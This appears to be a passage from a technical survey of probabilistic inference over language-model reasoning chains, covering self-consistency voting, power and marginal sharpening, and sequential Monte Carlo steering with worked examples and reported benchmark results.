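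The experiment shows that a cascade can run and that rejection can pick out successful conversations. It does not test whether marginalizing over thoughts improves accuracy, because the researchers did not compare inference methods. They also did not check whether any probabilities were calibrated. The program needed the concept to decide which conversations to keep, and a program answering a real question would not have the answer in advance.

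### Why inference over strings is hard

Dohan and colleagues name efficient inference as the core technical challenge. Rejection sampling is simple, but it wastes more work as chains grow. If each of 20 steps independently passes its check with probability 0.8, only about 1% of traces are kept. Importance sampling would keep them all, but, as described above, a few may have most of the total weight.

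Another difficulty is that language models write from left to right. If the program observes something late in the chain, such as a known answer or a verdict, the model has already written the earlier steps without using it. The researchers hoped to train models to fill in missing variables from what comes both before and after them. Such a model would propose thoughts that fit the observation, so fewer samples would be wasted.

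Dohan and colleagues write on the project's website that the framework makes it easy to apply SMC and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but the paper tested neither method. PPDL, the later language by Mandel and colleagues, lets developers run the same program with voting, importance sampling or particle filtering.

### Hand-written programs at Ought

Developers at Ought were writing chains of calls in the same period for a different purpose, which was to let people inspect and correct each step. *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches readers to build such programs. "Factored cognition" means breaking a reasoning task into many small, mostly independent parts.

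One program in the tutorial splits a question into sub-questions, answers each with a single model call, and pastes the answers into the prompt for the root question. Asked directly about the effect of creatine on cognition, the model replied that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. With one layer of sub-questions, it replied that the evidence was mixed. Some doubt can therefore reach the root answer if a sub-answer expresses it in words, but the program does not record how likely the alternatives were.

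When the tutorial's programs obtain probabilities, they use them to make a choice and then discard them. For a question about the effects of climate change, a model assigned a probability of 0.77 to searching the web, 0.22 to reasoning step by step and 0.01 to running a computation, so the program would run only the web search.

The programs in the *Iterated Decomposition* paper by Reppert and colleagues handled uncertain sub-answers by allowing an extra answer value and combining the answers with fixed rules. To decide whether a clinical trial used a placebo, one program had a model answer "Yes", "No" or "Unclear" for each paragraph of the article. The result was "No" if any answer was "No" or if all were "Unclear", and "Yes" otherwise. The program then combined this result with a separate judgement based on descriptions of the trial's groups.

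Anyone can read and criticise such rules, but the rules don't account for how sure the model was. If the model wrongly answered "No" for 1% of paragraphs, independently of one another, an article with 100 paragraphs would have a 63% chance of at least one false "No", which would override all the other answers. Such errors were evidently rare here, because the program classified 98% of 48 trials correctly, compared with 71% for the simpler program it replaced. But a plain keyword search reached 94%, so the task was too easy to be a good test of how to combine doubtful sub-answers.

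For harder questions, the programs passed on several pieces of evidence. They computed the probability that the model would say a paragraph did not mention the answer, and kept every paragraph for which this probability was low enough. On questions about whether participants had kept to their treatment, the share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9% to 76%. The next call received the text of these paragraphs without their scores, so the model had to weigh them itself. Even when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, the original answering step was correct only 77% of the time.

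The evaluation compared root answers with human-written reference answers on held-out sets of 20 to 135 items. Reppert and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, such as invented details and missed information, which showed the developers what to repair next. They did not measure calibration for the root answers, and the programs did not assign probabilities to them.

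## Voting over sampled reasoning and sharpening the answer distribution

Dohan and colleagues wrote chain-of-thought prompting as a sum over thoughts, but they did not test whether the sum gives better answers than a single thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method samples many chains of thought for the same question, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer.

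### Self-consistency as an estimate of the answer marginal

The marginal probability of a root answer a is m(a), where the latent variable z is now a whole stretch of reasoning. Self-consistency draws random samples, uses each answer's share of the votes as a Monte Carlo estimate of m(a), and picks the answer with the largest share. These shares estimate the marginal under the sampling distribution, which may differ from the model's own. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, which favours likely words more than the model's own probabilities do.

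In one question used by Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word each time, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, by different calculations. Wang and colleagues expected such agreement on the correct answer to be common, because mistaken chains are less likely than correct ones to agree.

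They tested four language models with 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with voting. The much weaker UL2 rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains on general knowledge were smaller. On StrategyQA, for example, PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. These comparisons set 40 chains against one, although five or ten chains were usually enough for most of the gain. The figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters solves 88.1% of GSM8K with one ordinary sample.

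Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole transcript, meaning the reasoning and the answer together. This gave PaLM an accuracy of only 59.9% on GSM8K. A transcript with probability p already makes up about a fraction p of the samples, so weighting it by p makes its expected contribution p². The weighted vote therefore estimates something close to Σ_z p(z, a | q)², which favours answers with one very probable transcript. When they adjusted the probabilities for length before weighting, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy returned to 74.1%.

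### What the vote converges to

More samples make the vote a better estimate of the model's favourite answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose there are two candidates and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time:

| Samples | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote converges to the answer with the highest marginal probability. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the gap in probability between the top two answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples.

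The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. If it gets 40% and six wrong answers get 10% each, it wins easily. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a one-billion-parameter Llama model at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 samples. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half of those the right answer was among the samples but lost the vote.

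Averages can hide these losses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared one sample with a vote of 64 on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, voting lowered it on 65.7% of the questions, and the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. The averages rose because the losses are mostly small. If the right answer appears in 10% of samples and a wrong answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If the right answer is the most common and appears in 50% of samples, voting can raise accuracy by up to 50 points, enough to offset five such losses.

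A program can at least stop sampling once more samples are unlikely to change the winning answer. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) samples until a Bayesian test, which allows for answers that have not yet appeared, indicates that the leading answer is very probably the one the model gives most often. The paper also estimates the accuracy that voting would reach with unlimited samples. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this limit was 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B and 93.3% for a weighted mixture of the two. Mixing models can raise the limit because, unlike taking more votes from one model, it changes the distribution that the votes come from.

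### Sharpening whole transcripts

To sharpen a distribution is to raise every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Likely outcomes gain and unlikely ones lose. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply this to complete transcripts, a method they call power sampling. With exponent α, the target is

p_α(z, a | q) ∝ p(z, a | q)^α

At α = 1 this is the model's own distribution, and for very large α nearly all the probability goes to the most likely transcript.

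The total needed for rescaling runs over all possible transcripts, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position in everything written so far, and rewrites the text from there on. It keeps the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α × r(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × r(new | old)]}

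where r is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such attempts it adds another block. With α = 4, this generated about 8.84 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as ordinary sampling.

On MATH-500, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with power sampling, close to the 78.5% scored by a version trained with reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so the sampler added 5.8 points of the 25.2-point gain. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the reinforcement learning version, which was trained on mathematics.

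Azizi and colleagues targeted the same distribution using sequential Monte Carlo, running 64 weighted candidates in parallel and resampling them as they grew. Their method matched or beat Metropolis-Hastings in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% with their method, taking 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding, and 70.6% with Metropolis-Hastings, taking 28.3 times as long.

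The benefits seem to shrink on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. Power sampling gained 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME problems, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A plausible reason is that once a model starts repeating itself, each further word is almost certain, so repetition lowers a transcript's probability very little.

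### The case for sharpening answers instead

The most probable transcript does not always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose that answer A has one transcript with probability 0.4, and answer B has two with probability 0.3 each. B is more probable, at 0.6. Raising each transcript's probability to the fourth power gives a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for A and 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 for B, so A has about 61% of the total. A overtakes B once the exponent exceeds about 2.4.

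Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, propose adding up the traces first and sharpening afterwards:

p_α(a | q) = m(a)^α / Σ_a′ m(a′)^α

| Answer | Original probability | Transcripts to the fourth power | Answer marginal to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

Marginal sharpening never changes the ranking of the answers. As the exponent grows, it moves all the probability to the answer with the largest marginal, which voting also selects given unlimited samples. It therefore shares voting's weakness, and if B is wrong in this example, sharpening raises the chance of an error from 60% to 84%.

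Karan and Du consider the preference for A an advantage. They argue that a step with one highly probable continuation is better than a step with several mediocre ones, which often leads the model into a dead end. This depends on where the mediocre continuations lead. If they lead to different answers, the single strong trace should win, and marginal sharpening would favor it too, because no other answer has a higher total probability. The two methods favor different answers when the weaker traces reach the same answer, and the argument about dead ends is much less convincing in that case.

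### The K-trace identity

Computing m(a) directly would again require a sum over all reasoning. When the exponent is a whole number K, Arzhantsev and colleagues avoid raising an unknown sum to a power. They start from

m(a)^K = (Σ_z p(z | q) × p(a | z, q))^K

The right-hand side is a product of K identical sums. Giving each sum its own index and multiplying out turns it into one sum over all combinations of K traces:

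m(a)^K = Σ_{z₁…z_K} Π_i p(z_i | q) × p(a | z_i, q)

The product of the terms p(z_i | q) is the probability of drawing exactly those K traces independently. The whole expression is therefore an average over random groups of traces:

m(a)^K = E[ Π_i p(a | z_i, q) ]

m(a)^K is the probability that K independent traces all end in a. In the example, four traces agree on B with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 and on A with probability 0.0256. A program could sample from the sharpened distribution exactly by drawing groups of four traces until all four in a group agree, then returning their answer. About 16% of groups would agree, and 84% of those would give B. Power sampling corresponds to a stricter rule that all four traces must match word for word.

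When the answer is a fifty-line program, four independent answers would almost never be identical, so the rule would discard nearly everything. But the identity depends only on the probability of an answer given each trace, and a model can compute that even for an answer the trace didn't produce.

### Writing one answer from many traces

The practical method writes a single answer, one token at a time, while consulting all the traces:

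1. Sample K × S traces, stopping each one where its reasoning ends, and divide them into S groups of K.
2. For each possible next token, compute its probability after each trace and the answer written so far.
3. Multiply these probabilities within each group.
4. Add up the products across groups, giving more weight to groups that found the answer so far more probable.
5. Rescale the totals, draw a token from them, add it to the shared answer, and repeat.

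If c is the answer so far and v a candidate token, the score is

score(v) = Σ_s W_s(c) × Π_i p(v | q, z_i, c)

where the product runs over the traces in group s, and W_s(c) is the product of the probabilities that those traces gave to c.

An exact sampler would multiply each term by one more quantity, C_s(cv), which Arzhantsev and colleagues call the continuation normalizer. It is the product of the probabilities that the group's traces give to an ending, summed over every possible ending of the answer after v. It measures how well the traces will still agree once v is chosen. Computing it would require considering every ending, so the decoder treats it as the same for all tokens and groups, which makes it cancel.

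Omitting the continuation normalizer can change which first token is most likely. For example, a group might contain two traces, each giving probability 0.6 to a program that starts with "for" and 0.4 to one that starts with "while". After "while", both traces lead to the same program. After "for", there are two possible programs, to which the first trace gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gives 0.1 and 0.9. The exact scores are 0.6² × 0.18 = 0.065 for "for" and 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 for "while", so "while" should have a 71% chance. Without the normalizer, "for" has a 69% chance, even though the traces then give most of their probability to different programs.

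Arzhantsev and colleagues checked for this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest programming tasks, by restoring the correction with eight weighted answers per problem. Both versions produced usable code for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these and differed only in names or imports for 15. The researchers judged the remaining six pairs to use the same logic. Omitting the correction therefore seems harmless for this model and kind of task, though they checked only one exponent, K = 4.

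Using a single large group (S = 1) also leaves nothing to average over, so one very confident trace can outweigh the rest. If three traces give B a probability of 0.9 and A 0.1, while a fourth gives B only 0.0001, the products are 0.00007 for B and 0.001 for A, and A wins even though B's average probability is 0.675. Such confidence is common once a model has finished reasoning. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred the answer it was writing over the next best option. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median preference was at least 20.4 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 700 million. Among samples for the same question, a strong preference did not indicate a correct answer.

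### Results on mathematics and code

The main experiments used Qwen3 models, which mark where their reasoning ends. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved with at most 8,192 tokens. Voting and sharpening both used 32 traces, and the ranges for sharpening cover four ways of dividing these into groups, from K = 4 to K = 32.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
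| One sample | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.296 |
| Voting | 0.932 | 0.854 | 0.309 |
| Marginal sharpening | 0.924–0.928 | 0.860–0.884 | 0.343–0.349 |

Voting did best on mathematics because the answers are short and easy to compare. The evaluation program extracts the final expression and checks symbolically whether two expressions are equal, so every trace that reaches the right value adds to the same count. Voting then takes the most common answer, whereas the sharpening program still draws its answer at random. Voting's lead is only two problems out of 500 at this length. It was much larger with a limit of 2,048 tokens, where voting scored 0.602 and the other methods scored 0.530 or less.

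Two correct programs rarely match character for character. If all 32 samples differ, each gets one vote, and the winner is little better than an arbitrary choice. This is consistent with voting's small gain over one sample on LiveCodeBench, from 0.296 to 0.309. The sharpening program generates one solution, with all the traces contributing to the choice. Once it has written a variable name, every trace continues from that name, even if that trace alone would have produced a different one, so differences in style no longer divide the support.

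Two programs that behave identically but use different names are still separate answers under the formal target. The advantage on code comes from scoring a shared text rather than from recognising equivalent solutions. The paper mentions two earlier methods that extend self-consistency to free-form text, but its experiments compare marginal sharpening only with single samples, exact voting and power sampling.

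The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test set of 175 problems. If so, sharpening's lead of up to four points over voting is up to about seven problems. That is a small number, but sharpening also beat voting on LiveCodeBench with the two smaller Qwen3 models and at shorter length limits. The exponent made surprisingly little difference. With 32 traces in total, every grouping scored within about half a point of the others on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

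Power sampling did not finish on Qwen3-8B because it needed more than four hours per question. With Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, it took 115 minutes per problem and solved 89.0%, while marginal sharpening took three minutes per problem and solved 91.5% to 92.7% in the main results. On MATH-500, power sampling scored below a single ordinary sample.

A later method combines the two kinds of sharpening. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, use one exponent for the reasoning and another for the answers:

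m_β(a) ∝ Σ_z p(z | q)^β × p(a | z, q), then p(a) ∝ m_β(a)^γ

Setting β = 1 gives marginal sharpening. A β slightly above 1 gives more likely reasoning more influence but keeps the alternatives, and a larger γ then concentrates probability on the best-supported answer. Their program samples several complete answers and scores each one under all the traces, so it doesn't need the continuation normalizer, but it can only choose among the answers it sampled. It had higher average accuracy than marginal sharpening and the other methods tested in all twelve combinations of three models and four sets of tests.

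### Accuracy at the expense of calibration

Sharpening makes the model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose the original probabilities in the example are perfectly calibrated, so that B is right in 60% of such cases and A in 40%. A program that draws its answer from them is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Drawing from the marginal sharpened with exponent 4 raises accuracy to about 57%, and always choosing B raises it to 60%. But the distribution sharpened with exponent 4 gives B a probability of 0.84, 24 points too high. With exponent 32 it would give B more than 0.99999, and B would still be right only 60% of the time. A program that reports confidence should therefore keep the original vote shares, though these may not be well calibrated either.

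The distortion is more harmful if the chain continues. In the director example, marginalizing favoured Italy. Sharpening the directors with exponent 4 changes their probabilities from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09. This raises the probability of France from 0.445 to 0.57, so France becomes the root answer. With still larger exponents, the program behaves as if it had committed to D1. Sharpening the final answer doesn't cause this problem, because no later step depends on it.

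## Steering generation with sequential Monte Carlo

Voting compares traces only after all of them have finished, so the program completes even those with a doubtful early sub-answer. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares traces while they are being generated and shifts computation to the better-supported ones. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) places the algorithm's origin in the particle filters of the 1990s, which estimate changing quantities, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements.

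Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed using SMC during generation to make a language model's output follow rules. They also released LLaMPPL, a programming library for this. Their short workshop paper includes demonstrations but no accuracy scores, so the measurements below come from later work. In most of this research, each step adds a word or a line rather than a whole sub-answer, but the mathematics is the same.

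### The target distribution

In one demonstration, the model has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. The program expresses this rule as a potential, a function that gives any text, finished or unfinished, a non-negative score. A program can apply potentials as factors while the text grows. The potential for this rule is 1 until a word exceeds five letters and 0 from then on.

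Write p(x) for the probability that the model produces the complete text x, and Φ(x) for the product of all the potentials. The target distribution is

g(x) = p(x) × Φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ_y p(y) × Φ(y)

The sum runs over every complete text y, and Z is the normalizing constant. When the potentials are all 0 or 1, Z is the fraction of the model's unguided texts that satisfy the rules. Rejection sampling then needs 1/Z attempts on average for each text it keeps, or 10,000 attempts if one text in 10,000 passes.

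Sampling from this target differs from searching for the most probable permitted text. With a wide beam search, Lew and colleagues got the continuation "no". Its probability is only about 1 in 125,000, but the much larger total probability of longer continuations is spread over a huge number of variants.

### Why masking gives the wrong distribution

Such a rule is usually enforced by masking. Before each draw, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. In the demonstration, masking produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The program could choose "mortg" because it has exactly five letters, but the mask then blocked "age", which would have completed the word.

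A two-token example shows the size of the error. Suppose the model's first token is "mortg" with probability 0.6 and "debt" with probability 0.4. After "mortg" it writes "age" with probability 0.95 and a full stop with probability 0.05. After "debt" it always writes a full stop.

| Text | Model | Masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| mortg. | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| debt. | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

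Masking moves all the probability of "mortgage" to "mortg.", which the model rarely writes. The target distribution instead divides that probability between the two permitted texts in proportion to their original probabilities, so "mortg." gets 0.03/0.43.

The program can correct this by giving each text a weight, which it multiplies at each step by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed. That total is 0.05 for the second token of "mortg." and 1 everywhere else. Masking draws the two texts with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and weighting turns these into 0.03 and 0.40, which are in the right proportion.

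### One step with four particles

A particle is an unfinished text or trace with a weight. SMC starts N particles with weight 1 and repeats three operations until all of them are complete:

1. **Propagation.** Extend each particle by sampling its next piece from a proposal distribution, which may be the model itself or a masked version of it.
2. **Weighting.** Multiply the particle's weight by [p(new piece | text so far) / r(new piece | text so far)] × [Φ(new text) / Φ(old text)], where r is the proposal's probability.
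3. **Resampling.** Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then give each the average weight.

The first ratio corrects for any difference between the proposal and the model. For a masked proposal, it equals the total probability of the allowed tokens, as in the example above. The second ratio ensures that each potential counts only once. If an unfinished text scores 0.5 and the finished one scores 1, the program multiplies the weight by 0.5 and later by 2, so the interim score cancels. A rough interim score can therefore guide the search without changing the target, unless it is zero, because multiplying a zero weight by later ratios leaves it at zero.

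The director example works the same way if each step is a whole sub-answer. Suppose four particles hold the answers D1, D1, D2 and D3, and the program weights each particle by the checker's acceptance probability for its answer.

| Particle | Weight | Normalized weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.8 | 0.364 | 1.45 |
| D1 | 0.8 | 0.364 | 1.45 |
| D2 | 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.55 |
| D3 | 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.55 |

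The actual numbers of copies are random integers. D2 disappears in 56% of resamplings. In 28% of resamplings, all four new particles contain D1, so the program is committed to D1 by chance before it looks up any birthplace.

For this reason, programs usually resample only when the weights have become very uneven. They measure this by the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 2.2² / (0.64 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 3.3

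The result would be 4 if all the weights were equal and 1 if a single particle had all the weight. With a threshold of a third of the particles, a program would carry these weights forward without resampling. The measure depends only on the weights, so it returns to 4 right after resampling, even if the four particles are identical.

The average weight, 2.2/4 = 0.55, estimates the normalizing constant Z, which in this example is the probability that the checker accepts a director (exactly 0.5). Resampling preserves the average weight and later factors multiply the weights, so the final average estimates Z for the whole program. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is Z for any number of particles. A root answer's share of the total weight can be biased, but it approaches the correct posterior probability as the number of particles grows.

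### Writing the model as a program

In LLaMPPL, a programmer describes what one particle does in one step, and the library runs the particles. `sample` draws a value, and `condition` multiplies the particle's weight by 1 if a statement is true and by 0 if it is false. `observe` fixes a value and multiplies the weight by the probability the model assigned to that value. A program for the director example would sample a director, observe that the checker accepts that director, and sample a birthplace. Lew and colleagues remark that the cascades of Dohan and colleagues rarely contained evidence of this kind, so forward sampling was enough.

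The choice of proposal affects how many particles a program needs. One task in the paper was to write a sentence that is likely after two different prompts. The first version of the program drew each token using one prompt and applied the other as a potential, while the second used both prompts to draw the token. Both versions had the same target, but the logarithm of the estimated Z was higher on average in the second. A higher average is better because the logarithm of the estimate falls short of the true log Z on average, and this average shortfall is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the output distribution and the target. In a chain of calls, the equivalent would be to show the model a search result before it names a director, instead of using the result only to score the name afterwards.

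Running many particles takes less computation than it may seem, because copies share their opening text and the library stores the model's computations for each shared passage. But resampling after every token requires direct access to the model. Lew and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface would have required a separate call for each token, with a longer input each time.

### Cheap and expensive potentials

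Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, divided potentials by their cost. A cheap potential can test every possible next token, so it can serve as a mask in the proposal. An expensive one runs only on text that a particle has actually produced. The experiments covered four tasks:

| Task | Cheap potential | Expensive potential | Score |
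|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a block-stacking plan in a formal language | Grammar of the language | Simulate the plan and compare the result with the stated goal | Agreement with the correct goal |
| Write Python code for data science | None | Run the unfinished code on a test case and look for errors | Passing the test cases |
| Turn a question into a database query in SQL | Grammar of SQL | Check that each column belongs to the table in the query | Correct query result |
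| Propose a drug-like molecule | Grammar of a chemical notation | Check that the unfinished molecule is valid | Standard index of drug-likeness |

They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for Python and one with eight billion for the other tasks, with ten particles for each weighted method. For Python, a step was a full line of code, since a program can't test half a statement. The ablation, which adds the components in different combinations, gave these average scores:

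| Method | Goals | Python | SQL | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Mask | 0.086 | – | 0.559 | 0.189 |
| Mask, weight correction | 0.083 | – | 0.597 | 0.228 |
| Mask, weight correction, resampling | 0.401 | – | 0.596 | 0.205 |
| Mask, expensive potential | 0.289 | – | 0.581 | 0.392 |
| Mask, expensive potential, weight correction | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.618 | 0.404 |
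| All of these with resampling | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

Resampling made a large difference on goals and molecules, a moderate one on Python and none on SQL. Correcting for the mask mattered less and helped most clearly on SQL. The expensive potential helped on every task, but on goals it added almost nothing once the program was resampling (0.401 without it, 0.419 with it).

With only the mask and the weight correction, importance sampling and SMC have the same target, but their goal scores were 0.083 and 0.401. With 50 particles the scores were 0.069 and 0.595, so at least one method was still far from the target. Importance sampling is more likely to have been far off, because the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between target and proposal.

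SMC also needed fewer particles than importance sampling. With the full set of potentials, SMC scored 0.552 on molecules with five particles, while importance sampling scored 0.389 with 50. The computationally intensive checks took at most about 0.03 seconds per token. A one-billion-parameter model with full SMC scored 0.125 on goals and 0.517 on molecules, more than the eight-billion-parameter model with a mask. On SQL, the smaller model with full SMC scored 0.348, below the 0.531 that the larger model scored on its own.

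### Whether a better approximation gives better answers

Loula and colleagues also tested whether methods that came closer to the target distribution scored better. They estimated log Z minus a bound on the KL divergence, because they could not measure the divergence directly without knowing Z. Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so this estimate was enough to compare the methods. They ran each method 100 times on one problem per task, chosen for its middling accuracy.

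Methods without the weight correction were further from the target on all four problems. Resampling brought the output closer to the target on goals and Python but made no significant difference on SQL and molecules. The researchers consider these results consistent with the scores, which is true of resampling on goals, Python and SQL. On molecules, however, resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 without significantly improving the approximation. On goals, the weight correction improved the approximation but not the score. These mismatches could be due to the choice of problem, since only one was tested per task.

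Their other test covered all the problems. They grouped equivalent outputs, summed the weights in each group, and correlated the totals with the scores. For goals, the correlation was 0.138 with importance sampling and only the grammar, 0.677 with the expensive potential added, and 0.793 with resampling as well. Across the same three setups, it rose from 0.218 to 0.570 to 0.826 for molecules and from 0.217 to 0.289 to 0.370 for Python. For SQL, it was about 0.8 throughout.

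The weights are therefore useful for ranking outputs, but a correlation, like average precision, does not measure calibration. Part of the increase also comes from a better target rather than a better approximation, because simulating a plan and comparing the result with the stated goal is already close to checking the answer.

With weaker potentials, SMC can do worse than ordinary generation. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Loula and colleagues with ten particles and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One task was to translate English into glosses, a written notation for sign language, and the potentials were heuristics such as whether the output covered the content words of the input. SMC scored 0.236 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while greedy decoding, which takes the most probable permitted token at each step,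 scored 0.339. When the task was to find names in a text, and the potential checked whether the names occurred there, SMC scored 0.578 and greedy decoding 0.434. Beam search scored 0.586 with about a third as much generation as SMC. The researchers ran the experiment to promote a rival training method, so they had little incentive to tune SMC, but the results show how much its performance depends on the potentials.

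### DisCIPL: programs written by a model

Writing potentials by hand for every new question would be impractical. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. In its system, DisCIPL, a planner (GPT-4o) reads the task and writes a LLaMPPL program. Many copies of a follower, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then run the program as particles. The planner's instructions included example programs for other types of task, but not for the one at hand. If its program crashed, the planner received the error message and could try again.

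One task was to write an 18-word sentence with "Glasgow", "in" and "and" as its fourth, eighth and eleventh words. The program lets the follower write freely up to each of these positions, then forces the required word with `observe`. A particle that starts with "The year begins" loses nearly all its weight, because "Glasgow" is so unlikely to come next. One that starts with "The students at" keeps much more, so resampling copies it. Every particle has the required words in the right places, and the ones that make sense get higher weights.

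The researchers tested nine types of sentence and paragraph task from the COLLIE benchmark, along with four puzzles, such as writing a poem of eight lines with eight words each. They used 32 particles for sentences, 8 for paragraphs and 16 for puzzles. The table gives the probability that a returned text obeys all the rules, with every task type counting equally. In the row for expert examples, the planner had also seen a human-written program for the same type of task.

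| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower alone | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| DisCIPL, SMC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| DisCIPL, SMC, with expert examples | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o is clearly ahead on paragraphs when the five task types are weighted equally, although the paper's own overall figures are nearly level, at 0.88 for SMC and 0.87 for GPT-4o. DisCIPL does better on tasks that require counting. For a sentence with an exact number of characters, GPT-4o succeeded 7% of the time and SMC 84%. But for a sentence that only had to contain three given words, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time and SMC 53%.

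Importance sampling obeyed the sentence rules more often than SMC did, but resampling improved the quality of the writing. A model rated SMC's writing 5.71 out of 10 and importance sampling's 5.30, both far below GPT-4o's 9.08.

Many failures came from the programs. About half of the initial crashes disappeared after the planner received the error message, but 18% of the puzzle runs still ended in an error. Other programs ran but gave wrong results. One generated exactly 102 characters, as the task required, and then added a full stop. Another converted each new word to lower case before comparing it with "Oxford", so it never found a match and kept writing until it reached the length limit.

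On the task with three required words, success fell when the number of particles rose above eight. The programs resampled after every word, using weights from a general prompt that did not mention the required words. Those words were improbable under that prompt, so resampling tended to remove the particles that had used them. Resampling less often, for instance only after a particle has reached a required word, would avoid this.

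In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) steered small models to use particular grammar in conversations with learners of English. For "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing", the potential checks for "enjoy" during generation and analyses the full sentence only at the end. With hand-written potentials for five such grammar skills, a model with half a billion parameters used the target grammar 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight.

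GPT-5.4 then wrote potentials for 1,222 skills, and all but four were usable after a script fixed common coding errors. Steered by these potentials, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.7% at the lowest level of English and 72.2% at the upper intermediate level. GPT-5.4 scored 95.4% and 96.6% at the same levels when it wrote the sentences itself. Steering is therefore mainly useful here if the application has to run cheaply or on the learner's own device.

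### From tokens to sub-answers

A step in the algorithm can be a token, a line of code, as in the Python task, or a complete model call that returns a sub-answer. PPDL, for example, resamples whole runs of a program between calls. Resampling at this level can save more computation, because dropping a bad trace early avoids every call that would have followed.

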